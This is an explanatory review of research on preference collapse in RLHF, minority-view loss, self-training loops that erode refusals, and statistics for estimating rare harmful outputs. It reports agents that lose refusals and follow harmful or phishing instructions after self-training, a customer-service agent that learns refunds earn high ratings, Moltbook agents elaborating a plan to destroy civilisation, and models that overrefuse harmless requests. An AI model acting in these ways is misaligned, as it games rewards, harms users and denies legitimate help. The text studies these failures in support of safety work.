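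A minority can also lose out earlier, during reward model training. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Training on such a reward would often push the model away from what the minority wants, whatever the value of β.

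### How realistic is the example?

The 98% figure describes where training would end under ideal conditions. Developers may stop earlier, which leaves more of the minority answer in place. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network can't represent the ideal distribution, a small β favours whichever achievable distribution earns more reward, even if that distribution is much narrower. The paper's prediction is qualitative and concerns rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid.

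The calculation also assumes that the reward model's scores are accurate. If the learned gap between A and B were only a tenth of the true gap, a β of 0.1 would correct the error exactly, and the model would give A 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues say that learned rewards are often inaccurate and that β may then usefully correct for this.

A 60–40 split can also reflect rater error rather than a conflict of values. In one widely used set of preference data, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues report that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If the 40% of votes for the worse answer are mistakes, amplifying the majority removes them, much as a majority vote does.

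Finally, the example allows only two answers. A third could explain both views. If 70% of people preferred it to A, and the reference model gave it as often as A, the odds in its favour over A would be about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1. The model would give this answer almost every time, but readers would still see the minority's view. Lake and colleagues found something like this in Llama 2's chatbot, which usually presented both sides of a disputed question.

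Real models can nevertheless be very one-sided. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% probability.

The proposed remedies have drawbacks. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one that should reproduce raters' preferences exactly, but the perplexity of the smaller model they trained, OPT-1.3B, rose from about 7 to over 2,300 because the new penalty didn't keep out meaningless text. They solved this by applying the new penalty only to answers that the reference model already considered reasonably likely. The new penalty therefore doesn't protect answers that start out very rare.

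Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty in two so that developers can encourage variety and closeness to the reference model separately. With one setting, the model matches the population's preferences, apart from any bias in the reference model. In practice, they got the best results from a compromise between that setting and ordinary training, because encouraging too much variety lowered quality.

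### Three ways to represent a minority

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims for a model that serves people with different values:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the full range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that people consider acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when asked.
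- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Preference collapse is a failure of distributional pluralism. A model that gives the majority answer 98% of the time might still argue the other side well on request. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* stresses that the three aims need different evidence. A model may change its answers when told to speak for a group but still represent that group inaccurately.

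Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating an opinion survey but an odd way to inform people. If a model matched a 60–40 split by sampling, 60% of users would hear one view and 40% the other, and possibly none of them would learn that a dispute exists. Overton pluralism would help someone who has never heard of the minority view, whereas steerability helps only people who know enough to ask for it.

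Karouzos and colleagues found a loss of variety on PRISM's contested questions. This doesn't show which of these aims the model met less well, because variety would also fall if the model gave the same balanced summary every time.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one view also makes it harder to steer towards another. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six dimensions, which made twelve runs per model.

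As intended, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt mentioned no perspective. But as training continued, they became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite perspective. This happened with supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO (which trains directly on preference data without a separate reward model). A weaker KL penalty made this decline worse in both methods that used one.

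To find out whether the models were refusing or failing to understand, Dierking and colleagues described one perspective and asked the models which of the two actions matched it. The models' ability to recognise the matching action declined at a similar rate to their steerability, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures. For the final Llama models, both steerability and recognition were close to zero.

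A model can score near zero without having lost the knowledge. It succeeded on a question only if it gave the right answer for both perspectives, so a model that always picked the trained action would score zero. Some models that could no longer choose the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with further training.

A small amount of training on recognition questions raised both recognition and steering scores on new questions to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may be specific to these tests. Still, the result suggests developers can give a model a firm default without preventing it from expressing other views.

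The experiment was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim it describes commercial chatbots, which learn from many objectives at once. But it shows that counting a model's default answers can miss a more serious loss.

Changing only the format of a prompt can also bring back variety. Chatbots normally receive each request inside a template with markers that show who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the template usually made five chatbots' answers more varied. For one set of story openings, the average difference in meaning between Llama 3's continuations doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38.

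Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default. A developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises departures from it. If ordinary training would give two views 98% and 2% of the answers, and the target is an even split, giving equal weight to the ordinary result and the target produces about 88% and 12%. The method changes how often each view appears but leaves the relative frequency of answers within each view unchanged. It has been tested only in two small settings, and it does not determine what the target should be.

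### Do different models give the same answers?

A minority view that one model has lost might survive in another, unless models converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the answers of more than 70 models were in meaning, using 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for metaphors or slogans.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a single model's answers to the same question was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

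These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high answers with different ideas would score. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't account for all of the similarity. But neither study collected human answers for comparison, and the paper leaves open whether the hivemind effect is real.

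They also re-examined the best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 81% used the river. The rest used many different images, including a pickpocket and a glacier, though much of this variety came from five models that sometimes listed several metaphors. So rare answers had not disappeared, and prompting alone could make the answers more varied. Sharing a metaphor is also weak evidence about whether models share moral views or overlook the same dangers.

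### How a lost view could make AI less safe

Shared blind spots are the most direct link between similarity and safety. If three models check one another's work and each misses a dangerous mistake 10% of the time, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same mistakes. The risk therefore depends on whether their errors coincide. Similarity scores do not measure this, because they also count agreement on correct answers, which is expected of good models.

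Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each answer or pair of answers they tested, and found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed. Developers use such systems to train and grade many other models, so a flaw in one system could spread to many of those models.

A minority may also recognise a harm that most people don't. If 10% of raters know a certain expression is a slur and always choose the answer without it, while everyone else chooses at random, that answer gets 55% of the votes. Preference training at β = 0.1 would then favour the minority's choice, raising it from half of the model's answers to 88%.

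But if 60% of the other raters prefer the version with the slur, perhaps because they find it funnier, the better answer gets only 46% of the votes and falls to 17% of the model's output. A mild preference for a joke outweighs a serious harm to a smaller group because raters only pick an answer and don't report how much is at stake. Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward for each group and training the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. Efforts to protect minorities can also fail when this information is missing, as when detoxification made GPT-2 worse at African-American English.

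A third argument is that losing minority views could hinder moral progress. Majorities have accepted slavery and denied women the vote, and people today are probably wrong about something comparable. If 60% of people hold a view but a model expresses it almost every time, and the model's answers then influence what people think, the next round of preference data may be even more one-sided. Wei and colleagues' analysis of users who come to like what they see shows how this feedback could entrench a view's early lead.

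This argument depends on how much people rely on AI models for their moral ideas, since dissent can survive in books, religious groups and political movements even if every chatbot ignores it. It also depends on whether the model can still make the dissenting case well. A model that gives the majority view by default but can argue against it is much less likely to lock in an error than one that has lost this ability, although users who never think to ask for the opposing case will benefit little.

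### How losing a view could make AI safer

Some minority views are dangerous, such as the belief that members of a certain religion deserve to be attacked. If 2% of a population held this belief, a model that matched the population perfectly would endorse violence in about 20,000 of every million answers to a question on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of matching, which they call distributional pluralism, also repeats common opinions even when they are harmful. Reproducing a population's views is therefore not a safe goal in itself.

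Variety can also be harmful when the user needs to act quickly. If someone asks what to do for an adult who has collapsed and isn't breathing, the model should say to call an ambulance and start chest compressions. Telling 2% of users to wait and see would make the model's answers more varied, but it would put those people at risk. Sorensen and colleagues say that random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

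The safety benefit of consistency comes from giving the same good answer in the same circumstances. The right answer can still depend on the facts. A choking baby needs different first aid from a choking adult, so a model that gave everyone the adult instructions would be consistent but wrong for babies. And if a standard answer is wrong for some group of patients, a model that always gives it will repeat the error for everyone in that group.

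### Which minority views are worth keeping?

One approach is to keep a view if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant share of people would accept it. This is roughly how Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer, though they add that developers may impose further restrictions, for example for safety. Evidence can help settle whether a medicine works, but it can't by itself settle how to weigh loyalty to family against fairness to strangers. Developers could use popularity to judge views on both kinds of question, but this would exclude a new moral insight and admit a widespread prejudice.

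Another approach is to exclude views that would harm people or deny them equal rights. This works well for calls for violence, but people disagree about what counts as harm. In the 1830s, several Southern US states banned abolitionist writing on the grounds that it would incite revolt. A safety filter based on those states' view of harm would have removed arguments for ending slavery, which were worth keeping.

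A third possibility is to decide by a fair procedure, such as a representative survey or a panel of citizens. The result depends on who takes part. Enslaved people would have had no place on a panel of voters, and a national survey today may include too few members of a small group to reveal what they know. Sorensen and colleagues raise the similar problem that it is unclear which population a chatbot with users around the world should represent.

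No single test works for every case, but the choice is easier if we separate a model's willingness to recommend a view from its ability to explain it. A model can tell a history student why people supported the Nazis without endorsing Nazism, and a moderator may need the same explanation to recognise modern propaganda. A model's ability to explain dangerous views can therefore be worth keeping, even if the model should never volunteer those views as advice.

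The main objection to preserving a model's ability to explain minority views is that a good explanation can also persuade. For most disputed values, this is a reason to keep the arguments available, because people correct moral mistakes partly by being persuaded. But if an ideology calls for violence, a developer might reasonably let the model describe the belief and its appeal but have it refuse to write new recruitment material.

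## Can recursive training remove safe behaviour?

Recursive training can remove safe behaviour. In several experiments, models that trained on harmless tasks they had set themselves became much more willing to carry out harmful requests. It is less clear that this happened because refusals were rare, since the training also rewarded the models for completing tasks, which could also weaken refusals.

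### Why refusals get little support

Refusals are rare in training data mainly because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous and the model refuses 99% of those. If a developer draws 16,000 ordinary requests for the next round of training, there is an 85% chance that none of them is dangerous. In that case, the next model learns from thousands of helpful answers and no refusals. Many self-training loops use only maths or programming problems, so they contain no dangerous requests. They also leave out cautions, since the answer to an algebra question wouldn't include a warning about mixing two medicines.

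If the loop did include dangerous requests, narrowing could make refusals firmer. One round of training on outputs sampled at temperature 0.7 would raise a 99% refusal rate to about 99.9%, if we treat the choice between refusing and complying as a single step. The danger comes from leaving those requests out, because a model that never trains on them might keep refusing, or it might start helping with them too, as it does with other requests.

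### The argument that isolated loops lose safety

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) that keep training on their own output. They try to prove that such a group cannot stay safe if it keeps improving without outside correction.

Their argument starts from a reference distribution, π*, which gives each possible output the probability it would have in an ideally safe system. Nobody can write this distribution down, but they assume that almost all of its probability falls on a set of safe outputs. They measure how far the agents have moved from it by round *t* with the KL divergence

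D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P_t(z)]

where P_t is the agents' own distribution and the sum runs over all outputs z. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes large when the agents rarely produce something that the reference distribution produces often.

In each round the agents generate N outputs, possibly filter them using their own judgement, and train to imitate the rest. Consider a group of safe outputs, A, such as refusals to explain how to make a nerve agent. The chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − P_t(A))^N, the same formula that governs drift. Wang and colleagues then assume that if the sample contains nothing from A or anything similar to it, the expected probability of A in the next round is at most

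(1 − η) · P_t(A) + r

where η is a number between 0 and 1 and r is a remainder. If η is 0.1 and r is zero, ten such rounds in a row leave A with at most 35% of its original probability. The assumption is plausible, because imitation training gives a model no direct reason to keep producing outputs that are missing from its data. But it is an assumption, and how well it holds for a large model depends on how much training on other subjects disturbs the model's refusals.

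The probability that A loses moves to other outputs. It may move to unsafe outputs, so that the model starts to explain how to make the nerve agent. Or it may concentrate on other safe outputs, so that the model gives everyone the same stock refusal where it once explained the danger and suggested alternatives. Both changes raise the divergence from π*, so Wang and colleagues count both as a loss of safety.

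### What the argument doesn't prove

The sampling formula applies equally to unsafe outputs, so on the same assumption a poison recipe would decay just as an equally rare refusal would. To conclude that safety falls overall, Wang and colleagues would need to explain why safe outputs decline more than unsafe ones. A lack of dangerous requests could be one reason, but their model covers only outputs, not the requests that prompt them.

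The argument also covers only the rounds in which a behaviour is missing. Under pure drift, gains in the other rounds exactly offset these losses, so the average frequency of refusals across many chains of models would stay the same.

A model that comes to favour some safe outputs over others counts as less safe only because Wang and colleagues define safety as closeness to the reference distribution, π*. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and the reference distribution refuses all of them. A model that starts to comply with 90% of those requests adds about 0.0002 to the divergence, using natural logarithms. Now suppose the reference distribution uses two equally good writing styles, each half the time, and the model comes to use one of them 90% of the time. That adds 0.51, more than 2,000 times as much, although nobody is less safe. The divergence becomes infinite if the refusals disappear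 completely, but also if a single harmless phrase does.

Wang and colleagues also appeal to the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Here it states that

I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

where Θ_t stands for the agents' parameters at round *t* and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Without outside correction, the agents cannot gain information about the human standard. But the inequality allows the amount to stay the same, as it would if each model copied its predecessor perfectly. It therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the information inevitably declines.

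A model can also carry information about a standard without following it. A model that always did the opposite of what the standard recommends would carry just as much information about it as one that always complied. The paper also defines the standard, π*, as a single fixed distribution, so its mutual information with anything is zero from the start. The inequality is useful only if we treat the standard as uncertain.

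Finally, a loop without new human feedback can still train on a permanent store of old refusals. The paper's model excludes this case because each update depends only on newly generated outputs. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim, that a loop with no outside correction and no stored examples may lose safe behaviour that its tasks do not exercise. The paper's formal conclusion, that the decline is typical, is closer to this claim than its title is.

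### Evidence from Moltbook and a small experiment

Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with threads from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one thread, agents adopted and elaborated an invented religion called Crustafarianism. In another, they added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. These threads are worrying, but Wang and colleagues don't count how often agents objected to such posts, and they don't report that anyone retrained the agents on the threads.

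Some of the examples are also ambiguous. When one post called on AIs to overthrow humanity, a bot replied several times with the same bland praise for the post's "architecture". The paper correctly classes this as a collapse into repetition, but the bot also did not join the call. When another agent posted a secret access key, others replied jokingly but warned people not to use it and advised replacing it at once. The paper treats these replies as collusion, though the advice was sound.

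The team also ran two self-training systems for 20 rounds, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner wrote problems and a solver learned to answer them by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries of what they learned to a memory. The team tested the models on 50 harmful requests, with text added by an automated attack to make the models comply. On a five-point scale, where 5 is the most harmful, the reinforcement-learning system's responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1. The memory system also became easier to attack, but more slowly.

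Both systems' scores also fell on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the memory system's fell more steeply. The models could have been settling on popular errors, since the voting results showed that the most common answer to a TruthfulQA question is often a misconception. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the agents' summaries spread mistakes from one agent to another.

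These results fit the prediction that safety declines, but they don't identify tail loss as the cause. The theory describes models that imitate a sample of their own outputs, not models that learn from rewards. Rewarding a model for solving problems can strengthen its habit of answering even when the sample still contains refusals. Separating these causes would require a comparison run with the same rewards and a steady supply of dangerous requests. The starting score of 3.6 also shows that the attack was getting harmful responses before the first round.

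Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies, two of which may conflict. One is to have an outside checker remove "high-entropy" samples, meaning unsafe or invented ones, before the next round of training. The other is to add diversity by raising the temperature or including some real-world data. A checker that rejected improbable samples would remove much of the added diversity, including rare refusals. The two remedies can work together if the checker judges content, as the rules and human reviewers in the paper's examples would. Real data would help most if it included dangerous requests with good refusals, because ordinary text contains few such examples.

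### Refusal rates during self-training

Larger studies confirm that refusals decline. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after several kinds of self-training. One method, Absolute Zero, has a model invent programming tasks and then learn to solve them. Every model they tested became less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and checked the models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

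Another model in the study learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had recently failed. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Some of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which complicates the result. A base model may fail to give harmful help because it can't follow the request properly, and tests count that as safe. Training that makes the model more competent could then lower its safety score without removing any refusals.

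Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, avoided this problem by starting with three small post-trained models that refused almost every harmful request. They trained each model for 500 steps with reinforcement learning on maths problems it generated itself. The table shows how often each model refused when given a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
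|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

The results with Absolute Zero were similar. The models' refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, then levelled off at around 70% to 75%. A model that refuses 70% of harmful requests is far less safe than one that refuses 99%, but it has not lost the behaviour. If refusal rates fell simply because the training data contained no refusals, we might expect them to keep falling after step 200, since the data still contained none. The remainder in Wang and colleagues' formula could explain a plateau, but only if it were large enough to preserve most of the original refusals.

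Liu and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of the loss. They identified the internal features that contributed most to refusals, fewer than 2% of those they examined. Switching these off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. They then penalised changes to these features during training. Refusal rates stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as without the penalty.

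This is a practical counterexample to the claim that an isolated loop must become unsafe. The penalty compares the model with a stored record of its original self and needs no new human judgement. Wang and colleagues would probably accept this, because one of their own remedies is to compare agents regularly with the original model and undo harmful changes. One drawback was that the models refused up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper also gives the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, which would make the result harder to reproduce.

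### Learning to act instead of refuse

A model can start refusing less often even when its parameters don't change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that keep notes on past tasks and consult them on new ones. The notes came entirely from harmless tasks, such as finding information on websites or moving objects in a simulated home. With these notes, all seven models tested carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On one test of web agents, GPT-4o complied with 50% of harmful requests, up from 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 23%, up from 17%.

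Longer prompts can distract a model, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where the agents updated their notes as they worked, GPT-4o complied with 51% of harmful requests with its notes and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the rise. In most of the cases they examined where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the notes described how to carry out a task. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe, even though every note was harmless on its own.

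Tail loss can't explain this result, because nobody retrained the models. The models could still refuse, but the notes gave them many examples of acting and none of holding back. The same thing could happen in reinforcement learning, where thousands of rewards for finished tasks might outweigh earlier training to refuse. This would also explain why refusals fall within a few hundred steps, which is fast for drift.

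Shao and colleagues found an even larger effect in a programming agent. After three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary software tasks, the agent's refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused did not lead to working harmful code. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and think for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

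A single event can sometimes be enough to remove safe behaviour. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned that refunds lead to good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Here the reward selected for a behaviour that was rare until the agent began to repeat it.

Selecting among several answers can also remove refusals. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for better ways to organise an agent's work on programming tasks. The winning design asked the same model for three solutions and combined them, favouring the most detailed. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This is close to the 4.8% expected if each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the system refuses only when all three attempts do. Repeated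 sampling makes harmful answers easier to find, just as it does rare correct ones.

Putting refusals back into the data helps. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep notes on harmful tasks they had refused, harmful compliance rose much less. However, the agents also became too ready to refuse, so they completed fewer harmless tasks. A training loop therefore needs examples that show both when to refuse and when to help, because adding refusals alone may not teach the difference.

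### When the common answer is the harmful one

Some harmful behaviour is already common, and narrowing could make it more common. In one widely used test set, about 9% of nurses' biographies are about men. If a model wrote "he" in 9% of its nurse biographies and "she" in the rest, five rounds of training at a temperature of 0.9 would cut the share of men to about 2%. No single biography would be offensive, but a model that almost never describes a male nurse may treat men in nursing unfairly when it screens job applications.

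Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for this kind of effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written. In some runs the model continued from the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in others it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples. Depending on the run, they either trained the previous round's model further or went back to the starting model each round.

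To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each of 28 professions, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy on men's biographies and on women's, then combined these differences into one figure, in percentage points. A larger figure means more unequal treatment.

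| Training data | Gap at the start | Largest gap | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Real openings, previous model trained further | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies, previous model trained further | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Real openings, fresh start each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, fresh start each round | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

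The comparison with human data is the most persuasive part of the study. Repeated training on the human biographies also damaged the model, cutting its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42% to 35%, but it did not widen the gender gap. Training on synthetic biographies with real openings lowered the score slightly more, to 32%, and widened the gap by about half. General deterioration therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase in bias.

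The effect on nurses was especially large. The model initially recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female ones. After five rounds of further training on biographies with real openings, the gap was 43 points. The model's bias against female attorneys also grew, from 21 points to 49.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that recursive training amplifies existing stereotypes, but their detailed results are more mixed. In the same run, the gap grew in 20 professions and shrank in 7. It almost disappeared for surgeons and fell from 15 to 5 points for rappers, both professions with many more men than women in the test data. For filmmakers it grew from 3 to 29 points in favour of women, which does not fit an obvious stereotype. On a separate test, the model preferred a stereotyped sentence in 58% of cases at the start, 61% after one round and 56% at the end.

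They also describe bias as an early warning, because it rises before other signs of collapse. This was true in the first round with real openings, when the gap grew from 13.2 to 15.8 points and the MMLU score hardly changed. But the largest rise came in the fourth round, after the MMLU score had fallen to 36%. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement mostly shows that the synthetic text was becoming easier to predict.

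In the run whose gap returned to 13.5 points, the gap may have narrowed because the model was making more mistakes about both men and women, rather than because it had become fair again. By then its MMLU score was 25%, the score expected from guessing, and it was also worse at identifying professions.

The study gives only weak evidence that narrowing caused the bias. The model's vocabulary stayed about as varied as before, and the researchers did not report how many of the synthetic nurses were men. The largest gap also appeared when the model continued real biographies. Their openings often reveal the person's gender, so they should have kept roughly the right number of male nurses in the data. Perhaps the model wrote more stereotyped or more generic continuations for these men, but we can't tell which from the overall gap.

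Even so, the study shows that recursive training can increase a harm that was already part of a model's ordinary behaviour, even if no one adds harmful material. Losing rare outputs is unlikely to help in such cases, because they include the exceptions to the stereotype.

Insecure software may be another such case. Shao and colleagues gave eight leading models pairs of programming tasks in which a tool written for a harmless first task could create a security problem in the second. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In another test, they hid malicious code in online software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. A training loop that copied these agents' usual behaviour would give later models many examples of unsafe work and few refusals to learn from.

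## Has a harmful behaviour gone when it stops appearing?

A harmful behaviour can disappear from tests and still turn up in use. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one response in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the behaviour. Over a billion queries, the model would give about 1,000 of these responses.

### What a clean test can rule out

If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible:

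(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a behaviour never appears in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A test of 10,000 prompts that produces no harmful responses therefore gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 harmful responses in a billion. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a harmful response.

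Tests in which a harmful behaviour never appears are a poor way to compare two models. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 20,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing in 10,000 trials. If training then makes it a thousand times rarer, the developer will probably see zero cases both before and after.

The rule assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If the judge catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Ten thousand harmless answers to ordinary questions put no useful limit on how often the model gives harmful answers to people who are trying to get them. Ten thousand answers to the same hundred prompts are weak evidence about any other prompt.

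### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests take only one or a few answers per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues took many more in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and added no text to trick the models. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely token, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

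| Model | Most likely answer | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five models had been through safety training, and four of them look almost perfectly safe in the first column. The larger Llama model and Qwen are tied in that column, but the Llama model does worse after 10,000 samples.

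Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more with this many samples. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of the requests would produce at least one false alarm. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's false alarm rate was much lower than that on most of Olmo's answers, but some of the answers counted as harmful in the second column may still be harmless.

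### Estimating what sampling misses

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate very low rates without billions of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on small language models with one to four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a model produced particular single tokens, which appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples, then gave each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

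The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate for that skew. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations did worse, but still better than plain sampling. The inputs were random strings of tokens and the outputs were single tokens, so the experiment was very different from a chatbot giving dangerous advice. Three later methods come closer to that situation.

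### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a particular behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure this for a few hundred prompts and use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value among many thousands.

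The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, the method assumes that

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest values on a suitable scale. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10^−6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will reach about 0.2%, and one in a million about 6.5%.

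To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the maximum among 90,000.

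The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that can be calculated directly from the model. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

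The method needs test prompts drawn from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their approach when it fails, or users who find new purposes for a model. The forecast depends on only ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate. They checked it only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts.

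### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They build an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, sample k answers from it, and correct for the fact that it gives harmful answers too often:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge calls answer xᵢ harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it.

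Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in five. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the 100 appearances add up to 0.05. Dividing by the 500 samples gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the answer would have only a 5% chance of appearing at all.

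The method works best when the unsafe version's harmful answers resemble those the original model would give. The researchers therefore either let the original model influence each token or have it take over after the first few. They tune the steering strength and other settings on a tenth of the prompts.

Across the five models in the table, the method's estimates from 1,000 samples per prompt mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless prompts. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was largest when the behaviour was rarest.

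That check cannot verify the lowest rates. Some of the paper's estimates are below one in a billion, and nobody has confirmed those by direct sampling. The comparison also left out prompts for which no harmful answer appeared. Even at higher rates, sampling is imprecise, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

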